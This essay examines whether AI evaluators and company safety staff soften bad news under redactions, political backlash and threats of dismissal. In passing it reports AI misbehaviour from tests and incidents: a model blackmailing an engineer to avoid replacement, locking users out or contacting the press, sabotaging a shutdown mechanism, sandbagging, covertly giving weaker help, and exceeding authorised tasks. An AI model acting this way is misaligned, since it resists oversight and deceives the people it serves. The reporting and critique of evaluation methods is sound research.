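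In its November review, METR accepted the "low" rating but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra went further in a personal blog post that month, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

These two positions can be compatible. An early-warning threshold is supposed to trip before a catastrophe becomes likely. But the public would probably want to know that a model might have crossed the threshold, even if experts agreed that a catastrophe was not yet likely.

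### A published verdict with missing evidence

Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing its conclusions, including the one about the threshold. This suggests that a company with a redaction right will not always use it to suppress bad news.

Not all of METR's findings were bad for Anthropic, however. Amodei had argued in September for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and METR's main estimate supported that argument. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had also published estimates of at least 1.5 and later about 1.7 in the system cards for its new models. METR also published its criticism of the August wording and its suggestion that the company might have crossed a threshold, which were a harder test of whether unwelcome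 findings could be made public.

METR does not seem to have been looking for an alarming result either. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Evaluators who change their minds during an investigation are more believable than those who find what they predicted, but outsiders still cannot see most of what changed METR's mind.

METR told readers that important evidence had been redacted, and it did not soften its conclusions to fit the evidence that remained. The redactions still made those conclusions easier to dismiss, and McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

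An AP story (2026) opened with an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and many people will have read only that finding. Whether Anthropic had redacted the evidence made no difference to them, but it mattered a great deal to scientists and officials who wanted to judge the number for themselves.

### How a redaction changes a reader's mind

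Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has crossed a danger threshold, or odds of 1 to 4. The evaluator has two independent pieces of evidence. One is a trend in public benchmarks, which is twice as likely if the company has crossed the threshold as if it has not. The other is a set of internal training records, which are six times as likely. (These numbers are invented.)

A reader who sees both pieces of evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 2 and then by 6, which gives 12 to 4, or a 75% chance that the company has crossed the threshold. If the company redacts the training records, the reader reaches only 2 to 4, or 33%. The evaluator's conclusion, "We think it is plausible that the company has crossed the threshold", is the same in both versions and fairly describes either probability.

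Without the missing records, even a reader who fully trusts the evaluator has to guess what "plausible" means. An evaluator can reduce the guesswork by giving a number, as METR did for the overall acceleration, but only readers who already trust the evaluator will be persuaded by a number without its evidence.

Anthropic let METR include scores from unreleased models in its published assessment. Mowshowitz explains that these scores make it much harder to believe that ability jumped only once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Sceptics can argue this from the released models alone. If Anthropic had removed the scores, METR could still have written "about twice as fast", but the remaining data would have supported the sceptics much better.

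A company can produce this effect without singling out unfavourable evidence. Suppose it removes everything about training methods and computing power, whatever the evidence shows. Most of the best evidence about whether AI is speeding up a company's research is of this kind, so readers are left with benchmarks and polls. If the internal evidence had been reassuring, the same rule would have made the company look worse than it was.

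Redactions can also make readers more alarmed. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case and that its public arguments were just the part it could share. A sceptic could conclude from the same gaps that METR had little more than benchmarks. If both had seen the evidence, they would have been more likely to agree, or at least to find out why they disagreed. METR itself found much of the missing evidence ambiguous, so neither should be very confident about what it contains.

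Evidence that a company leaves out of a report is even harder to notice than a redaction, which at least shows readers that something is missing if the evaluator is free to mention it. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that material out.

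### Public evidence or trusted judgement

In September, about six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra considers the science of how humans might lose control of AI so immature that it makes little sense to ask evaluators to certify companies' claims as true or false. Cotra thinks evaluators should instead work like scientists, producing new evidence about the risk and how companies manage it, and publishing it so that others can reach their own conclusions.

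More detailed public reports could help companies learn from each other. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' reports to find out how those rivals handle problems such as monitoring, but the reports are rarely detailed enough to copy from. Competitors have social and legal reasons not to share such details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly through publication.

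Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies and currently know too little to contribute much. A catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone, but they gain far less from faster progress than company employees do. They could judge the evaluators, and Cotra expects their involvement would also lead the industry to adopt standards that make different trade-offs between safety and speed.

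Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and have to deal with redactions. METR's report on OpenAI's July accident included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as METR could. By METR's own account, this was not true of the November assessment.

The argument for confidentiality is strongest where evidence of a danger would also help others create it. To prove that AI has sped up its research, a company might have to show which training methods worked and how much computing power it devoted to them. Rivals could use these details to speed up their own research, which is a safety concern for anyone worried about a race between AI companies. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping rivals in this way, and McCandlish argued that the details were also commercially sensitive.

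Anthropic's reason is also convenient, because the same redactions protect its lead. An outsider cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor. METR recorded the reason but did not endorse it. Cotra's hope that companies will learn from each other's reports applies mainly to safety practices, which Anthropic could share without explaining how to train a better model. But in an investigation of research speed, safety practices are hard to separate from training methods.

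Evaluators may also have to accept confidentiality to get access. Anthropic says it gives evaluators information it cannot publish so that they can share reasoned conclusions about it. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have shown it less, and the public might never have learned about the acceleration. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them. Drug companies and the scientists who run their trials have argued over similar limits on publication.

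An evaluator can make a company's redactions more trustworthy by checking whether they are justified. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw drafts with and without the redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers still had to trust METR, but they did not have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it had removed.

Another option is to let someone outside the company read the whole report. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full evidence without giving it to competitors. Transluce will send OpenAI's board committee its unredacted findings, but the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Legislators would be more independent, though most of them would need expert help to understand the evidence.

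## Does public and political backlash make evaluators more cautious?

Evaluators can face backlash even when they have access, funding and the right to publish. Since 2025, critics have dismissed warnings from AI evaluators and developers as alarmism, politicians have attacked the people who issued them, and customers have turned against companies that disclosed problems. Some evaluators and developers chose their words differently afterwards, but no public evidence shows that backlash made an evaluator withdraw or soften a finding.

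### The price of a false alarm

Everyone can see when an evaluator's warning does not come true. A danger that the evaluator missed may never cause harm, and if it does, people may not connect the harm with the evaluator's report from the year before.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. Warning about a safe model costs the evaluator F, in ridicule and lost influence. Staying silent about a dangerous one costs M, but only if someone traces the harm back to the missed finding, which happens with probability t. An evaluator who cared only about reputation would warn when

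p × t × M > (1 − p) × F

In an example with invented numbers, M is ten times F. If people traced every missed danger back to the evaluator, the evaluator would warn whenever p was above about 9%. If they traced only one in ten, p would have to be above 50%. A correct warning can also look wrong if the company fixes the problem in time. If that happened to half of all correct warnings, it would raise that threshold from 50% to 67%.

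Evaluators whose readers and donors already fear AI may lose more by missing a danger than by raising a false alarm. A company has another reason to hesitate before publishing its own tests, because critics can quote what it discloses, a risk that a rival avoids by publishing nothing.

### Blackmail and whistleblowing

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card describing the model's safety tests. In one test, the model read fictional company emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It frequently threatened to expose the affair. The story spread under headlines such as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

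Software developers were angrier about another test, in which the model reported its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had posted that if Opus 4 thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or lock the person out of their systems. In replies collected by VentureBeat, one developer vowed never to give the model access to his computer, and another asked Anthropic's staff whether they had lost their minds.

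Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context. His new version added that the behaviour required unlimited access to tools and an "unusual but not super exotic" style of prompting. This was a correction, since the system card had listed similar conditions from the start. He also wrote that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage", which is harder to reconcile with the card, where Anthropic had advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. That advice would be pointless if no ordinary customer ever wrote such instructions.

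Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn or softened its published findings after the backlash. The changelog in its *System Card* (2025) lists a new footnote, minor formatting fixes and corrected numbers for a coding test. In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger blackmail study that covered 16 models from several developers. It also let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, compare an early version of Opus 4 with the released one in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. This was easier to permit because the released version did significantly better.

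Bowman himself later became more guarded about what such tests mean. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with him and Fish, he described a test in which the model tried to frame someone for insider trading by emailing "competitor.employee@competitorcompany.com". He reasoned that the model surely knew this would not work, so it was probably playing along with a story. He concluded that these transcripts were informative but predicted real behaviour less well than people might think. Weakening a claim because of evidence like the strange email address is not the same as softening it under pressure.

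Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that the reaction would teach other companies to disclose less. Her examples predate the reaction, so they do not show this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published only a thin safety document weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April. Withholding embarrassing test results also does not fully protect a company, because outsiders can run similar tests once the model is on sale. Days after the Opus 4 launch, the research firm Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even after testers told it to allow the shutdown.

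In a second uproar, in June 2026, critics objected to Anthropic's conduct rather than a test result. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed, in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, that the model would give less effective help with some requests about developing frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible (Willison, 2026). Here the backlash produced more openness, but critics learned of the practice only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and a more cynical company might conclude that it should disclose less.

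### Criticism that ought to change a finding

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the evidence for AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had lived with their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, but rarely counted how often a sign appeared by chance. Their research programme collapsed after one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed his own recordings and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

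Summerfield and colleagues found four similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. One of their examples came from METR's early work, when it was called ARC Evals. In this often-retold story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not.

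In another case, researchers studied "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, by instructing a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It did so, and they warned that models might hide their abilities from evaluators. But the experiment could not rule out that the model was simply following instructions. A careful author would conclude only that a model can underperform when told to.

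Unlike backlash, this kind of criticism gives a reason to read the evidence differently, and it would be just as valid if the result had been reassuring. A complaint that a finding will frighten customers, or that its author belongs to the wrong movement, does not change what the experiment showed. Motive can still be a reason to check someone's work, and Summerfield and colleagues noted that most of the scheming papers were written by a small, tight-knit group who feared powerful AI and might over-interpret what they saw.

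David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used the critique by Summerfield and colleagues to attack evaluations more broadly, saying it showed that they rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously, and had acknowledged that some studies were well designed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose study they had credited with a strong control condition, complained of "getting lumped in".

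Sacks had a point about the blackmail study, however. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, told Transformer that he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risk. His team closed off the model's other options one at a time, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and unreachable. The model could still have accepted its replacement, so the result shows what it may do under pressure, but gives little evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

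The field seems to have responded to the substance of the critique. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, thought its main recommendations were hard to dispute, though people disagreed about how many studies deserved the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepted many of the limitations and looked for incidents outside the laboratory instead, but still called the emerging behaviour concerning. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) extended the criticism to more stages of the research.

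The UK institute's later work was carefully worded too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and reported "no confirmed instances". They also reported that two of the models often refused to take part in the research. This does not seem like softening, because "confirmed" leaves open the possibility that the test could have missed something, and the refusals were themselves unwelcome news.

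### How METR chose a headline

A randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The result was awkward for METR because its earlier research had shown AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and many of its staff worried that humanity was unprepared for highly capable systems. In *Notes on Scientific Communication*, METR (August 2025) says it considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising that programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them.

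There were good arguments for emphasizing the overestimate over the slowdown. The overestimate was statistically more robust, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero, and METR expected the overestimate to hold in more settings. But METR was confident that it had measured a real slowdown among these programmers. It also reasoned that its general view of AI might be wrong, in which case playing down a conflicting result would mislead people. It put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and used the title and subtitle to detail who the programmers were and what they had worked on.

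METR feared that hurried readers would misunderstand the result, and does not mention fearing punishment. Either fear can lead to the same edit, since an evaluator can justify removing almost any alarming sentence by predicting that someone will misread it. METR kept the result and added context, which is a good rule for alarming findings as well. However, this account relies on METR's own recollections, and the study was not a test of one company's products, where the company could have denied METR access.

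METR also wished it had been clearer about the limits of its best-known result, a graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Many people thought the graph covered all kinds of work, but it covered only software tasks that a computer could score. The graph later drew criticism of its methods, including Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026 a METR researcher published a note on common misinterpretations, which, according to METR, listed limitations and restated the core finding, and METR did not retract the trend.

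METR also writes in its notes that it avoids tests that would provoke strong emotions without being meaningful, even if it loses influence as a result. So Lynch and METR disagreed about whether shock was a legitimate aim, and an evaluator who follows METR's rule will sometimes look cautious for reasons unrelated to backlash.

### Attacks from Washington

On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He meant that the company was shaping the rules to suit itself, and he blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. He was responding to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, not to a test result.

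Clark called the attack "perplexing" and stressed that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with remarks by Vice President JD Vance, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The company's leaders had become more conciliatory in public, but there is no sign that its safety findings softened. Two weeks after the accusation, METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

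The next wave of backlash was larger and reached evaluators directly. After Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Sacks, by then a former AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy. Trump's allies also attacked Amodei personally, as *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports.

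Critics singled out METR's staff for their ties to effective altruism and to AI companies. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a post by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders. It also likened AI safety groups to a "censorship industry", but neither point is relevant to whether an agent escaped its sandbox.

METR kept publishing unwelcome findings. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that lawmakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Republican Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, which was called "Rogue AI", so even the US president's party was not united against such warnings. According to METR's *Updates*, METR warned on 6 October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. On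 22 October it reported that an employee and a Redwood researcher had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. In November it published its review suggesting that Anthropic might have crossed a danger threshold.

This record counts against a strong chilling effect at METR, but some of the work must have begun before the attacks, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts. METR was also unusually secure financially, having announced in August about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months. An evaluator that hoped for federal contracts might have reacted differently, and it would be hard to notice if it stayed silent.

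The campaign did not make warnings unpopular, either. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. She observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. Warnings from company leaders may explain that better than the attacks, but either way METR had a large audience for bad news.

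### Pressure from the other side

Some of the same critics thought METR was too close to the companies to judge them harshly. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too closely tied to the top developers. One complaint was that a lead investigator of OpenAI's July accident is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he had joined after the investigation ended. A tie like that would give an evaluator a reason to go easy on OpenAI, whereas the charge about effective altruism implies that evaluators exaggerate.

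Gyges and Bak-Coleman had likewise argued that METR's ties made it a weak or compromised check on the companies. An evaluator who wants to answer such critics has a reason to be harsh, and harsh reports do earn praise. In August, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's account of the July accident disappointing. The next day he responded to the outside investigators' account with "Holy shit" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He had complained that OpenAI left the most important questions unanswered, so he was probably praising the investigators' report for being informative as much as for being alarming.

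An evaluator criticized from both sides may limit itself to statements that nobody can refute, such as how many attacks a monitor missed. Apollo Research anticipated a similar problem in January 2024, when it wrote that evaluations were not yet strong enough to survive a company's challenge in court. Demanding better proof makes test results more reliable, but it could also lead evaluators to leave out an early, uncertain warning about a serious danger. Readers would be unaware of the omission and would find the report more rigorous.

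### Standard and Poor's against the United States

In the best-known case of a rater angering a government, the credit rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) lowered the United States' rating from AAA, the top grade, to AA+ on 5 August 2011. The government did not pay for this rating, so it could not punish S&P by taking its business elsewhere.

Hours before S&P announced the downgrade, Treasury officials told the agency that it had overstated future government debt by about $2 trillion. S&P lowered its forecast of 2021 debt from 93% of national income to 85%, but went ahead with the downgrade, mainly citing political deadlock over the budget. The Treasury was right about the error, but whether the correction should also have changed the rating depends on how much the original figure had mattered to the decision. Treasury officials accused S&P of finding a new rationale once the old one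 failed, and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner said that the agency had shown "terrible judgment".

In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for up to $5 billion, alleging that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis to win business. S&P called the suit retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of U.S. government debt. Harold McGraw, the chairman of S&P's parent company, swore that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had phoned him three days after the downgrade and warned that the government would look closely at S&P's conduct. Geithner denied making any threat. A judge let S&P seek evidence for its claim.

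The case ended in a settlement in February 2015, when S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and formally retracted the retaliation claim. A company may retract a claim just to get a settlement, so the retraction proves little. The timing of the investigation, which had begun before the downgrade, is a better reason to doubt retaliation. So is the treatment of Moody's, which kept the United States at AAA in 2011 but still paid nearly $864 million in 2017 over similar conduct.

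Even if the lawsuit was not retaliation for the downgrade, it could have frightened other raters, who saw only that the first rating agency the Justice Department sued was the one that had downgraded the United States. S&P kept the country at AA+ during the lawsuit and after the settlement. Fitch waited until 2023 to make the same cut and Moody's until 2025, but they may simply have thought American debt was safer than S&P did.

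## What happens to safety staff inside AI companies who report bad news?

A company's own safety staff usually learn of a problem before any outsider. They can read the logs, ask the engineer who trained the model what went wrong, and keep testing for months. But their findings might embarrass the company that sets their pay, decides whether to promote them, and requires them to keep most of what they know confidential. An outside evaluator that offends one company can still work for others, while an employee depends on a single company.

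Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares that they receive gradually over several years. In a hypothetical case, a researcher is due shares worth $3 million and thinks that a blunt report would raise the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. The report could then cost the researcher $300,000 on average, before counting salary. Even a researcher whose job is safe has a reason to be lenient, because a finding that delays a product can lower the value of shares they already own. But many safety researchers took the job because they worry about AI, and some will report bad news whatever the consequences for them.

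### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July accident at Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

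OpenAI said that the firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

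The researchers denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They wrote that they had not leaked details of a new model design to the news site The Information, and that the resulting article had undermined their own work. By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that it was for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she had reported her mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

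The two sides' accounts conflict less than they first seem to. OpenAI may have objected to how Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders, rather than to the fact that they did. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), it emerged later in October that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to disappear on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had passed on model designs. It also had recent reason to worry about security, since the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

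Because the messages deleted themselves, OpenAI may be unable to show what the researchers sent, and the researchers cannot show that they sent nothing confidential. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. A careful researcher and a nervous company could honestly disagree about whether he removed enough.

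The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI punished a breach of confidentiality or used one as a pretext. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. That argument does not depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith, because the company made the rules, investigated the suspected breaches and decided the punishment, and it has not shown outsiders the evidence. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons for keeping quiet about a dismissal, but their silence also makes an unfair dismissal hard to detect.

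On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

### How fear could change a finding

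Korbak and colleagues warned that the firings had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct it had accepted a month earlier, they wrote, everyone there would be "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI disagreed. In an internal memo it gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became more cautious. The people who warned of this have an obvious interest in the claim, although they had worked closely with the colleagues they were describing. The firings could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI was right about all three, because an employee who does not know which message got Korbak fired can only be sure of staying safe by sending fewer messages.

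The harm from fear of reporting a problem would depend on how many people know about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who knows has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, and that fear reduces this to 5%. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 99% to 64%. If five people know, it falls from 67% to 23%. The harm would therefore be greatest in small teams working on secret models, where an outside evaluator is also least likely to find the problem on their own.

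A researcher can also report a problem in a weaker form, for example by raising it in a meeting but leaving it out of the document that executives read.

In July, before the firings, 394 OpenAI staff signed a petition calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The petition made popular the word "pacing", which Wang had coined. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues carries little risk, but a safety researcher who writes that a particular model should not be released may be the only person whose name is on that judgement.

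### Positive tones and exit agreements

Google is the best-documented example of a company softening its own researchers' work. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to present its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

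The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. But Reuters saw correspondence showing that the authors had removed all references to Google's products, after a draft had mentioned YouTube. Readers of the final paper would not have known that its concerns applied to the authors' employer. Comparing the draft with the final version gives much stronger evidence of softening than a complaint about atmosphere does. The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that she had resigned, but she said that it had fired her.

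In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

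Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But the threat could work without being carried out, as an evaluator's fear of losing access can. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the threat explained a former employee's praise or silence. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

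Other people who left OpenAI in 2024 described limits on their work there. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of highly capable AI and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such systems, said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. He also thought his warnings would be more convincing from outside, because people often dismiss an AI company's warnings as hype (Fortune, October 2024).

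Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, wrote in a resignation statement that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Safety staff with too little computing power cannot run some of the tests that would produce bad news, so a company can avoid some unwelcome findings without editing their reports.

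A similar dispute arose in 2025 over research on AI's economic effects. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, wrote in a farewell message that OpenAI's team was becoming "a de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central, citing WIRED. At least one other researcher had left with similar concerns. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo, arguing that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. That aim is reasonable, but it gives managers a reason to withhold a finding until they can announce a solution with it.

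Most of this testimony comes from people who resigned. Colleagues who found the review process reasonable were more likely to stay and had less reason to talk to journalists, so the accounts probably exaggerate how common the problem was. Except in the case of the Google paper, the accounts rarely identify a specific sentence that was changed. But people who accepted such changes and kept their jobs would be as hard to find as those who thought the process was reasonable.

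### A shelved model and an unheeded warning

Internal safety staff can also stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

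OpenAI's decision to shelve the model counts against the idea that AI companies routinely bury what their safety staff find. The company gave up a product launch because of an unwelcome result, and a senior employee explained the result in public. But the circumstances made this unusually easy. After the July accident, releasing a model that ignored its instructions could have been far more damaging than a delay. OpenAI also had other models in development, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. News of the firings broke three days after news of the shelving, so the company could act on a safety team's results and dismiss some of the team's members at almost the same time.

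Months before the Hugging Face accident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick if the company was to meet its release dates. This account comes from the House Democrats' letter, which cited the New York Times. Constantin adds that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to earlier questions from Casar.

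Around the time of the letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the accident with its new monitors and that they had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors built in the spring might have done worse, because an attack is easier to catch after it has happened. But the replay suggests that the two employees were worried about the right thing.

The two employees do not seem to have suffered for their warning, but they were overruled, which may happen to staff who report bad news more often than being fired. The Astra team could point to a test and a standard that the model had failed, whereas the two employees apparently had only their judgement that existing safeguards were inadequate. Executives under pressure to ship can dispute a judgement more easily than a failed test. The lawmakers now want OpenAI to continue a pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models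 until independent oversight is in place.

### What whistleblower laws cover

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (full text in VentureBeat).

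In a letter to OpenAI published by Senator Schatz's office that summer, politicians pointed out that the company required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and safe channels for reporting concerns, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly for safety staff who report bad news. It and two other measures would cover different people and different kinds of bad news.

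| Measure | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |
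| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

SB 53 goes further than many whistleblower laws because it protects employees who report dangers that aren't illegal. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

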